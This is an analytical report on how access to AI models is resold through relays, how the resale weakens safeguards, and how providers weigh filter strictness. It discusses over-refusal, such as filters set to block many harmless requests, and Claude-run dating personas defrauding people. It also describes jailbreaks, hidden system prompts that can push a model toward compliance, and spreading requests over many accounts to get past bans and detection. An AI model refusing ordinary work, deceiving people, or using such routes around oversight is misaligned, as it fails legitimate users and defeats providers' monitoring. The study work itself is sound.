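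Whether AI providers compete in this way depends on whether they face consequences when a harmful request succeeds. If customers, courts and governments blame the company whose model helped the attacker, no provider wants to be the easiest target, and attackers' freedom to choose between routes pushes providers to strengthen their safeguards. That pressure disappears if nobody can trace the harm to a provider, or if the provider earns money from the attacker without facing consequences. Resale through a relay can weaken the pressure by making the source of an answer harder to trace.

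### What happens when a provider can't keep its tiers apart?

People do switch to less protected routes in practice, and defenders respond. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes what happened when British banks began checking PINs instead of signatures for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals took cloned cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without the physical card rose far more than the banks had forecast. The banks kept PIN checks in shops, and many then protected online payments too by issuing devices that checked PINs.

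Böhme and Moore's model also explains why a defender might wait before closing a weak route. The defender faces 25 possible threats and isn't sure which is cheapest for the attacker. With moderate uncertainty, a defender that must choose all its protections at the start buys 12, and attacks succeed in 2.4% of rounds. If it can add protections later, it starts with 9 and learns from attacks where it needs more. Attacks then succeed in 6.1% of rounds, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. Waiting is reasonable for a bank that can absorb a few fraudulent payments, but much less so if a single successful attack could kill many people. Böhme and Moore also point out that their model leaves out the harm that poor security does to the public.

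An AI provider can also stop offering the permissive route, an option the banks lacked for most of their customers. Suppose a company earns $8 million a year more from its vetted tier than it would by serving the same customers through the ordinary tier. If all of the vetted access leaked to unvetted buyers, the company would expect to lose $300 million through lawsuits, lost business and government action. If the loss is proportional to the share that leaks, the company gains from the tier only while that share stays below about 2.7% (8 ÷ 300). Above that, it does better to close the tier or apply the ordinary filter to it. Everyone then faces the strict setting, including the honest security testers the tier was meant to serve. Resale in this case removes the better terms instead of spreading them, as it did when the software firm abandoned its poorer market.

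A case in June 2026 shows how this can happen, although resale didn't cause it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both for everyone.

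Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explained that blocking only foreign access was impractical on a service that many customers share, so a worldwide shutdown was the easiest way to comply. American customers lost access too, although the order didn't target them. When a company has to separate two groups of customers and can't, the stricter terms may apply to both.

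The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, a new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. Even before the change, Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. Ordinary users thus faced stricter filters than would have been needed if the filters could tell defenders from attackers.

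The stricter filter had a limited effect on what an attacker could do elsewhere. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but an outside expert, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, agreed. After reviewing an analysis of the research, he said it showed no risks that weren't already present in other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). For this task, q was about the same on several routes, so tightening one mostly gave people a reason to use another. The same tightening would have restricted people more on tasks that only Fable 5's underlying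 model could do.

Safeguards therefore converge towards strictness only where a provider controls access. A provider can withdraw its own vetted tier, but not a rival's model or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Does competition loosen safeguards?

A provider that tightens its filters may lose customers. Anthropic acknowledged this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), noting that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. The company also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a policy it said had "real costs" for its customer relationships.

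AI companies can have a business reason to loosen their safeguards. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one in which two competing AI companies each choose whether to do so. A company does best if it quietly loosens its safeguards while the other stays strict, because it gains profitable customers and still benefits from its rival's caution. If we score that outcome 4, each company gets 3 if both stay strict, 2 if both loosen, and 1 if it alone stays strict. Loosening is therefore better for each company whether its rival is strict (4 against 3) or loose (2 against 1). Both companies loosen and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had stayed strict.

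This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result follows from how the scenario ranks the outcomes, so it isn't evidence that real companies rank them that way. If the looser company expected to take the blame for an attack, as in the weakest-target game, being the only loose company could be the worst outcome, and each company would have a reason to stay strict.

Some evidence suggests that strict filters send honest customers elsewhere. In July 2026, Soni and Singh of the news agency Reuters reported that Hugging Face, a New York startup, had used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse data from a hack after leading American models declined the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a security review in which OpenAI's coding tool Codex mapped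 out possible attacks but refused to go beyond a certain point, so the reviewers finished with GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3. These cases show that some customers switch for particular tasks, but not that providers are losing many of them, and the letter is an argument for open models.

The route-choice model also applies to these customers if b is the chance that safeguards block an honest request. Suppose a security analyst has a job worth $500 and the official route blocks 80% of such requests. With the same prices as before, the official route is worth $90 (0.2 × 500 − 10), and the open-weight model, despite its weaker capability, is worth $190. If the provider cut its mistaken blocks by 85%, from 80% of the analyst's requests to 12%, the official route would be worth $430 and the analyst would return to it. The provider can win this customer back without helping anyone with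 a harmful aim, as long as its filter can distinguish honest requests from harmful ones.

Attackers who lose access may have less reason to return. Cisco Talos, a security vendor's research unit, says in *The safety penalty* that state-sponsored groups moved to models they ran themselves after providers banned them. It adds that Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, while most organisations lack that expertise. In the model's terms, the state-sponsored groups and Hugging Face both have a low c for open-weight models, and an ordinary hospital or school under attack has a high one. A strict filter can then hinder an inexperienced defender more than it hinders an experienced attacker, much as Commey's restriction can delay defenders for longer than the adversaries it targets.

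Providers have started to relax some filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model, fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5 could now help users more often with tasks such as understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described this as a loosening of the model's guardrails, while Anthropic presented it as a reduction in false alarms. Both descriptions can be true, but they have different implications for misuse.

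Suppose a filter handles 10,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful, and blocks 500 harmless requests and 9 harmful ones. The provider could reduce the 500 to 75 by requiring stronger evidence of danger before blocking a request, but this might let through two more harmful requests. It could instead train a better filter that blocks only 75 harmless requests and still blocks the same 9 harmful ones. Either change would reduce wrongly blocked requests by 85%, but only the first would lower the effective safeguard level for someone with a harmful aim.

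Competition is most likely to weaken protection when even a better filter can't tell legitimate users from attackers. A person fixing a hospital's software and a person planning to attack it may both ask a model, in the same words, to find flaws in the same code. Answering helps both of them, but if the provider refuses, the defender may switch to a provider that will answer.

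## How is access to AI models resold, and on what scale?

Most of the evidence on resale concerns people in China who buy access to American models, especially Claude. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest account. Providers measure and bill the use of a model in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Much of the investigation rests on interviews and circumstantial evidence, as *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out, so it is a better guide to how the market works than to its size.

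### Who does what

Account suppliers are at the top of the chain, and they open accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. They depend on sellers of foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and on a trade in identities for accounts that must pass an identity check.

Relays need many accounts at once. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes pools of dozens or hundreds of accounts, some run by separate wholesalers and others by the relays themselves. The relay sends each request through one of these accounts and deducts the cost from the customer's balance. If the provider closes that account, traffic moves to another in the pool. Retail resellers buy access from relays in bulk and sell smaller amounts on shopping sites such as Taobao.

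According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain, and most participants handle one or two links. This division of labor keeps transaction costs low because a retailer doesn't need to know how to open a foreign account, and an account supplier doesn't need to find customers. It also makes the chain easy to repair. When a provider shuts down a relay, the suppliers and customers remain, and somebody else can reconnect them within hours.

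Chinese law probably helps keep the sellers small. AI services in China must register and pass a security assessment, which relays don't do. The authorities seldom punish small operators, but the risk of punishment grows as the business grows. A market of many small sellers tends to compete harder on price than one with a few large ones, as in the example of the medicine resellers.

Companies outside China also run services that offer many models through a single API. The legitimate ones have agreements with the providers and charge roughly the official rates. A relay works much the same way for the customer, but it has no such agreement and charges far less.

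### Who buys, and why

Qian found professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers, along with companies that use relays for internal work or build them into their own products. Many want a model that isn't sold where they live. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article from mid-2026, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude for writing code, although capable Chinese models were easily available to them.

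A person who gets past the regional restriction still needs a way to pay. Anthropic expects an overseas card with a matching billing address, but a relay takes yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The relay solves the payment problem once and spreads the cost over all its customers. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Economist, describes how resellers and users pay for American models with cryptocurrency-funded cards, including cards from issuers that barely check the cardholder's identity.

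According to the WIRED article, people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with some effort, yet Lenhard found relays selling OpenAI's and Google's models as well as Anthropic's. Those relays probably compete more on price and convenience than on access.

Lenhard identifies three main uses for relays: buying cheaper tokens, avoiding regional restrictions, and copying models by distillation. Looser filters aren't among them, though some customers may want them without saying so on a public forum. Still, they don't seem to be why the market developed.

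### How a dollar of usage comes to cost one yuan

Qian found that relays usually charge about 1 yuan for usage that would cost $1 at the official metered price. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of 86%. Lenhard, whose company sells protection against this kind of fraud, tracked 49 relays in June 2026 and found that the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar.

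Sellers advertise these prices openly, but it is much less certain what customers get for their money and how the relay can afford those prices. Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals" because the relay makes money by reselling access, by giving customers less than they paid for, and by keeping records of what they ask.

A relay can buy a flat-rate subscription and divide it among several customers who would otherwise pay metered prices. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200 a month, or about 1,400 yuan. If the relay charges 1 yuan per dollar of usage at official metered prices, it has to sell $1,400 of usage a month to cover the fee. With 20 customers, each can use $70 worth and pay 70 yuan, or about $10. Before other costs, the relay makes 600 yuan a month if the plan's limits allow $2,000 of usage and loses 400 yuan if they allow only $1,000.

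Qian says that the usage from a heavily used plan would cost far more than the plan itself at metered rates, but gives no figure. The gap is evidently wide enough to attract large companies. Chinese AI companies have saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, according to a joint US advisory published in September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Subscriptions probably don't explain the lowest prices, though, because a relay charging 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage would have to get about $11,000 of usage out of each $200 plan every month to break even.

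Anthropic has offered new API accounts $5 of free credit, and suppliers open accounts in bulk to collect it. At the usual price, $5 of credit sells for 5 yuan, or 71 cents, so suppliers profit only if an account costs less than that to open. A programmer who uses $500 of Claude a month would use up the credit from a hundred accounts.

**Discounts.** Resellers can also buy through programmes meant for companies or universities. An ordinary discount is far too small to explain the resale price, since a reseller who paid half price would spend 50 cents on a dollar's worth of usage that resells for 14 cents. But a programme that gives away large amounts of credit could be a cheap source. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that fraudsters setting up accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations.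 This is good evidence that people abuse these programmes, but it doesn't show how much of the resold access comes from them.

**Stolen cards and keys.** An account paid for with a stolen card costs the relay almost nothing, as does a stolen API key, the secret code that lets software charge its use of a model to somebody's account. Lenhard also describes operators who pay for access, use it and then reverse the payment. Anthropic said in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that relays create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and often use keys stolen from legitimate customers.

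Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market for stolen keys. According to David's summary in *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and a few lost as much as $1 million before anyone cut off the access. At a resale price of 1 yuan per dollar of usage, $100,000 of stolen usage would sell for about $14,000, so the victim loses about seven times what the reseller takes in. Google believes that one service offering unlimited use for about $60 a month runs on stolen keys.

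Thieves have also specialised. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which linked groups searched for poorly protected AI systems, checked that the access worked and sold it. Researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. This figure indicates how actively thieves are looking for access, but because the targets were decoys, it doesn't measure how much they steal.

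Qian could not establish what share of resold access is stolen. Anthropic and Google have direct evidence of theft, but their investigators look for fraud and may give less attention to relays that quietly share out paid subscriptions.

**Model substitution.** A relay sits between the customer and the provider, so it can send a request to a cheaper model and relabel the answer. Suppose a customer orders a job that would cost $10 on Anthropic's best model, and the relay runs it on a model where it costs $1. The customer pays 10 yuan ($1.43), believing this is an 86% discount, but has paid 43% more than the official price of the model used. The relay makes a profit without any subsidy or theft. Customers had complained about substitution for some time before researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security institute, audited 17 relays and found that it was widespread.

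Relays can also bill for more tokens than the same work would use elsewhere. Some of this may be deliberate, but it also happens when a relay keeps switching accounts. A provider charges much less for text it has recently processed for the same account, and switching loses that saving. If a job that would officially cost $1 shows up as $2 of usage, the customer pays 2 yuan, and the real discount is 71% instead of 86%.

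**Customers' logs.** A relay can keep every question and answer that passes through its server. Logs from programming work are especially valuable because they show a strong model solving real problems and often whether the solution worked. Another company can train its own model on them. Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that relays resell access just to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs.

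In May 2026 there was no proof that relays were selling logs systematically. Four months later, Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. Intermediaries had recorded their users' conversations and sold them. Anthropic also concluded that another Chinese company, MiniMax, had set up a relay through a shell company to harvest conversations. It inferred this purpose partly because the relay sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

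At least one AI company has bought logs, and another appears to have started reselling access to get them. But this doesn't show that a typical relay makes most of its money from logs. Nobody has published what a log sells for, and a relay operator who wants to impress people when explaining low prices has a reason to exaggerate the income from logs.

### Is this still arbitrage?

Sharing out a subscription is ordinary arbitrage. The relay buys access at one of the provider's prices and resells it for less than another. The provider could narrow the gap by raising the flat fee or tightening the plan's limits. Reselling a university discount works the same way. Both practices break the provider's rules, but so do many other kinds of arbitrage, and the economics are the same. Free credits are a borderline case. Anthropic does offer a price of zero, but only to new customers, and the reseller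 gets it repeatedly by pretending to be many new customers.

Resellers of stolen access have low costs because someone else is billed for the usage, not because the provider offered a low price. Competition among resellers or a change in the provider's prices can close an ordinary price gap, but neither would stop theft. Even if a provider charged the same price in every country and on every tier, a reseller with a stolen key could still undercut it. Raising metered prices would make keys more valuable to steal.

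Model substitution isn't arbitrage either, since the customer gets a different product. If a relay sells access at a loss to collect logs, the customer gives it data as well as money in exchange for access.

A relay that charges 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per dollar of usage could be doing any of these things, or several at once. If, for example, it got 60% of its capacity from subscriptions at 18 cents per dollar of usage and the rest from stolen accounts at 2 cents, its average cost would be 11.6 cents (0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 2). It would then make a profit at 14 cents, even though it would lose money at that price if it used only subscriptions.

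We can therefore infer little about safeguards from the discount. A customer who pays 86% less than the official price may be getting the same filtered model as everyone else, through a shared subscription.

### How large is the market?

No one has a reliable figure for the number of relays, their customers or their revenue. Several partial measurements exist, each of a different thing.

The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026, cites an occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to American models. According to 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea, the article put the number of sellers in China between thousands and tens of thousands. Even the low end of that range is too many for relays to be just a handful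 of specialist services for AI laboratories.

Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that researchers at the security company Team Cymru scanned the internet and confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days. The total later passed 80,000. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so an AI provider can't remove most relays by persuading one or two hosts to act.

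The number of servers can differ from the number of sellers, because one business can run dozens of relays, and a group of friends or a small company can run one just for itself. Qian mentions Chinese developers who built their own because they didn't want a stranger to see their data. Including these private relays in the count would overstate the size of the commercial market.

The count could also be too low, because a scan that recognises mainly one kind of software will miss relays that use something else. More than 99% of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two programs, but Lenhard found that almost every relay he examined ran one of two others. The two studies may therefore have looked at largely separate parts of the market.

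Team Cymru also measured traffic for one cluster of relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. Uploads averaged about 46 gigabytes per relay, which would be a lot of text, but the traffic may include images and other files. The figures cover only one cluster, and a whole office can share one address, so extrapolating them to 80,000 relays would be a guess.

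Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects belong to people in China rose above normal in the days after new American models came out. Customers may have been rushing to try the latest model, but Chainalysis says the data can't confirm the cause. Blockchain records also leave out everyone who pays by WeChat or Alipay, which may be most of the market.

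Other evidence is weaker. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suggests that Chinese demand was part of the reason. Qian may well be right, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies. Lenhard quotes an anonymous user of a Chinese forum who described distillation as "a multi-billion RMB industry chain" in which many big players earned hundreds of thousands a day. The user offered no evidence, and Lenhard doesn't confirm the claim.

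### Copying models through relays

AI companies are among the largest identified customers for resold access. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) in order to copy its abilities. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

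The companies gained access through commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treated relays as something a few laboratories had designed for copying, when a much larger public market already existed. The mixed traffic supports that objection, because a laboratory can hide among ordinary customers only if a relay has many of them.

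By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, an average of about 1.6 million a day. Over shorter or similar periods it attributed 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Zhipu and 400,000 to Xiaomi. Most of these companies wanted the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, which is especially useful for training another model.

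Alibaba's campaign shows that the companies' supply chains overlap. It used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account supplier can apparently serve several competitors at once, just as it can serve students and software companies.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, from customers who thought they were using its own model, Kimi. This is model substitution in reverse, because the customers got a model that was harder to obtain than the one they asked for. Moonshot kept at least some of the answers as training material, so it had a reason to bear the cost.

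The most relevant case for the weakest-safeguard argument involves Zhipu. Its researchers wanted to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models and began with Anthropic's Fable, but abandoned it because Anthropic's filters degraded the results so much. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, according to Anthropic expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Zhipu, a capable organisation with access to several routes, acted as the route-choice model predicts, but it had to switch models because it did not get the lowest safeguards on Anthropic's best one.

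Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using account records and internet addresses that it hasn't published in full, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI named five of the same companies and StepFun, and described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on data from the American companies, so their account isn't necessarily independent.

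China's commerce ministry replied that companies all over the world use distillation, according to 안, who discloses a business partnership with MiniMax. Two weeks later, The Information reported that China's internet regulator had questioned all seven companies that Anthropic had named and was concentrating on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator was probably concerned that Chinese users' data had gone to an American company, but such an investigation makes it harder to dismiss the forwarding as Anthropic's invention.

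### How much of the traffic is harmful?

Nobody has published a measurement of this. Team Cymru could see how much data moved but not its contents. It found 17 relays that uploaded 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they downloaded, which Markovic reports could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Ordinary programming could also explain the ratio, because coding tools often send a model long files and the whole conversation so far, and get back a few changed lines.

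The answer also depends on what counts as harm. Every request from a barred region breaks the provider's rules, even a student's request for homework help. Copying a model harms its developer and may spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, but most of the requests used to copy it look harmless individually. Fraud and hacking are closer to what filters and account bans are supposed to prevent.

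Some misuse of AI models passes through relays. Anthropic described a network of dating apps on which about three of every four profiles were personas run by Claude. These personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, mostly to people in the United States who had to pay to keep talking. The great majority of the accounts involved belonged to relay networks based in China. Anthropic added that many other misuse cases in the same report had also relied on resellers.

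This means that relays are common among known cases of misuse, but misuse could still be a small share of relay traffic. Suppose relays carry 10 million requests a week, 10,000 of them fraudulent, and all other accounts send 2,000 fraudulent requests. Relays would then account for 83% of the fraudulent requests (10,000 ÷ 12,000), although only one in a thousand of their own requests was fraudulent.

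Anthropic is better placed than outside researchers to find the real share, because it can examine requests from accounts it has traced to relays. But the result would cover only the relays it had detected, and those that hide most carefully may have different customers.

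## What happens to each safeguard when a request goes through a reseller?

Suppose Anthropic has banned someone for running a fraud campaign, who then buys credit from a relay to continue it. They ask Claude for a web page that imitates a bank's login screen. The relay forwards the request through one of its own accounts and passes the answer back. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out, the customer can't tell whether the answer is the provider's exact response or a substitute.

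The connections on either side of the relay are encrypted, but the relay has to decrypt the request to forward it. It can therefore read and change everything that passes in either direction, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). In the simplest case, the relay sends the text to Claude unchanged.

### Refusals and filters

In that case the built-in safeguards are intact. The request for the fake login page reaches Claude in the same words, so Claude is as likely to refuse as if the banned customer had asked directly. Anthropic's filter also checks the same text. An ordinary account has the standard filter, but the result could differ if the relay's account belonged to a vetted customer with adjusted filters.

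Software that uses a model usually sends a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. A less honest relay can replace this prompt or add another. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, warn that a hidden system prompt could induce a model to comply with harmful requests. A relay can also edit the model's answer before passing it to the customer, and the model's built-in safeguards don't apply to those edits. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a demonstration in which an intermediary rewrote a well-behaved model's response.

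Some relays seem to add instructions. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to 20 relays and to the official APIs. The official API counted one question to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as 36 tokens, while three relays counted it as more than 4,400. Each of the three reported 4,224 of those tokens as cached, meaning that the same text had been processed recently. A hidden system prompt would produce this pattern, but so would false accounting. Even if the extra text exists, nobody outside the relays knows whether it makes the model more permissive or stricter, or just tells it to act as a programming assistant.

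A relay can also be stricter than the provider. At one of the 20 relays, Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, compared with one on the official API. Another relay disabled three of the researchers' access keys after the model had refused a question on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues don't know why, but a relay has a reason to be strict, because the provider may close the account it used to send customers' harmful requests. That reason is weaker when replacement accounts are cheaper.

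### Repeated attempts

Account-level safeguards are much weaker on this route. Anthropic's earlier ban applied to the fraudster's own account, so it doesn't stop a request sent through someone else's. If Anthropic notices the request and closes that account too, the relay sends the next request through another account.

This matters because most filters are imperfect, so much of the protection comes from stopping people who keep trying. If a filter blocks 90% of independent attempts, closing an account after the third attempt limits its owner to the 27% chance of success calculated earlier. Through a relay, the same person can make twenty attempts against the same filter, which raises the chance to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). To keep it at 27% over twenty attempts, the filter alone would have to block about 98.4% of requests, letting through less than a sixth as many as before.

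Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose 80% of people with harmful aims want something the filter always catches, and the other 20% want something it catches half the time. The filter still blocks 90% of first attempts (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). After three attempts each, 17.5% of these people have succeeded, and after twenty, only 20% have, so a ban after the third attempt makes very little difference here.

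But people can learn from being refused. If someone's chance of success rises from 10% on the first attempt to 20% on the second and 30% on the third, they have about a 50% chance of succeeding within three attempts (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). In that case, access through a relay gives them time to practise. The 88% figure is best read as an illustration of why persistence matters, because nobody has published how real attackers' chances change from one attempt to the next.

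### What the provider can still detect

Qian argues that relays undermine an important part of AI safety policy, because the provider sees the relay's internet address instead of the user's, and a suspension does the user little harm.

Qian extends the argument to Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns across many accounts and conversations. Clio once helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write search-engine spam. Spam is repetitive, so it leaves a visible pattern however many accounts the spammer uses. The pattern is much fainter when someone splits a harmful plan into innocent-looking questions and sends them through different accounts.

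Suppose a relay spreads the hundred requests of the fraud campaign described earlier at random over 200 accounts. Few accounts will carry more than two of them, and the fraud requests will be mixed in with other customers' homework and programming requests. Unless the relay passes on some identifier for each customer, only the relay can tell that the hundred requests came from the same customer.

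However, relays don't always spread requests so thinly. Some keep a customer's session on one account, and switching accounts loses the discount on recently processed text. Switching also doesn't hide the earlier part of a conversation. Models generally keep no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation again each time, as Lin, Wan and colleagues explain in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). If the fraudster spends fifteen messages improving the fake login page, the fifteenth request contains the previous fourteen messages, whichever account carries it, and the filter can check them all. But the provider can no longer link separate conversations to each other, or link this customer to the person it banned.

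A provider can also look for relays instead of individuals. Anthropic found relay networks behind both the dating-app personas and the campaigns to copy Claude. Those operations were huge, though, so investigators had a lot of activity to examine. Someone who needs one dangerous answer may send only a few dozen requests. This kind of detection is therefore most useful against spam, fraud and copying, which require many requests, and least useful where a single success does the damage.

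### When a different model answers

If the relay substitutes a different model for the one the customer requested, that model's built-in safeguards apply, along with any filters its operator uses. These may be weaker or stronger than the customer expected.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the CISPA audit mentioned earlier in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They began with the published code for papers at two large AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used at least one relay. They then searched for other code that called the same addresses and identified 17 relays, which appeared in the code for 187 academic papers. They audited three of these relays; Qian's article wrongly says they audited all 17. The three relays all sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as sold by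 one relay. The tests ran from September to December 2025.

The researchers checked each endpoint's identity with a fingerprinting tool that sends it a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

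Only four of the eleven endpoints behind the 45.83% figure matched cheap, small open-weight models. For example, two relays' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model small enough to run on a good home computer. Another four matched a newer or more capable model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The remaining three matched other versions of DeepSeek's models.

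The fingerprints can also be wrong. In a test on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. Relays whose fingerprints matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, where a model that small would normally do far worse. Those relays may have used different models for different requests, or the fingerprint may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, not proof.

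They tested safety on one model from each company, using 100 harmful requests from a collection called JailbreakBench and 50 from another called AdvBench. They disguised the requests with four known jailbreak techniques, and another AI model scored how harmful each answer was. The largest differences they describe are these:

| Model | Collection | Jailbreak | Official API | Through relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
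| GPT-5-mini | JailbreakBench | Base64 | 0.02 | 0.04 at one relay |
| GPT-5-mini | AdvBench | Base64 | 0.01 | 0.05 at one relay |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | JailbreakBench | FlipAttack | 0.90 | about 0.67 at all three |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | AdvBench | FlipAttack | 0.95 | about 0.82 at all three |

One relay's GPT-5-mini was two to five times as harmful as the official version under one technique, while Gemini-2.5-flash was less harmful through every relay under every technique. DeepSeek's model changed less, and in both directions. Each increase for GPT-5-mini is equivalent to only about two more fully harmful answers (0.02 × 100 or 0.04 × 50), while the fall for Gemini on JailbreakBench is equivalent to 23 fewer. In this sample, resale made safety unpredictable but did not lower it uniformly.

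Gemini's lower scores may not mean that its safeguards were stronger. The relays' Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 37% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for the official version, although the fingerprint matched the right model at all three relays. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. A model that reasons less might fail to decipher a disguised request, or give an answer too poor to be dangerous. In the route-choice model, q may have fallen while b stayed the same. The relays' version would then be less helpful to all users, including those with harmful aims.

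### How common is substitution?

Other audits have found similar problems at very different rates. Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one API, and collected 275 answers for each model at each gateway. They used a classifier to judge whether each answer came from the model the gateway claimed to be using. For GPT-5, the share of answers that matched ranged from 13% at one gateway to 97% at another. The official API also scored 97%, so some intermediaries did deliver the model they sold.

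Lin and colleagues also tested memory. They told the model about an identity and a preference, talked about other things, and asked about both near the end of a 25-turn conversation. At turn 24, the official GPT-4o passed in all five runs, while the model served by one gateway passed in only one. The gateway may have used a weaker model or silently dropped older messages to save money. Dropping messages would also weaken safeguards. If the fraudster says at the start that the login page is for stealing passwords and later asks only for help with a button, the model and the filter would have little evidence of fraud once the first message is dropped.

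Wu and colleagues tested relays on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, by comparing the relays' answers with fresh official ones. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship between a relay's price and its accuracy, so a high price is weak evidence that a relay is honest.

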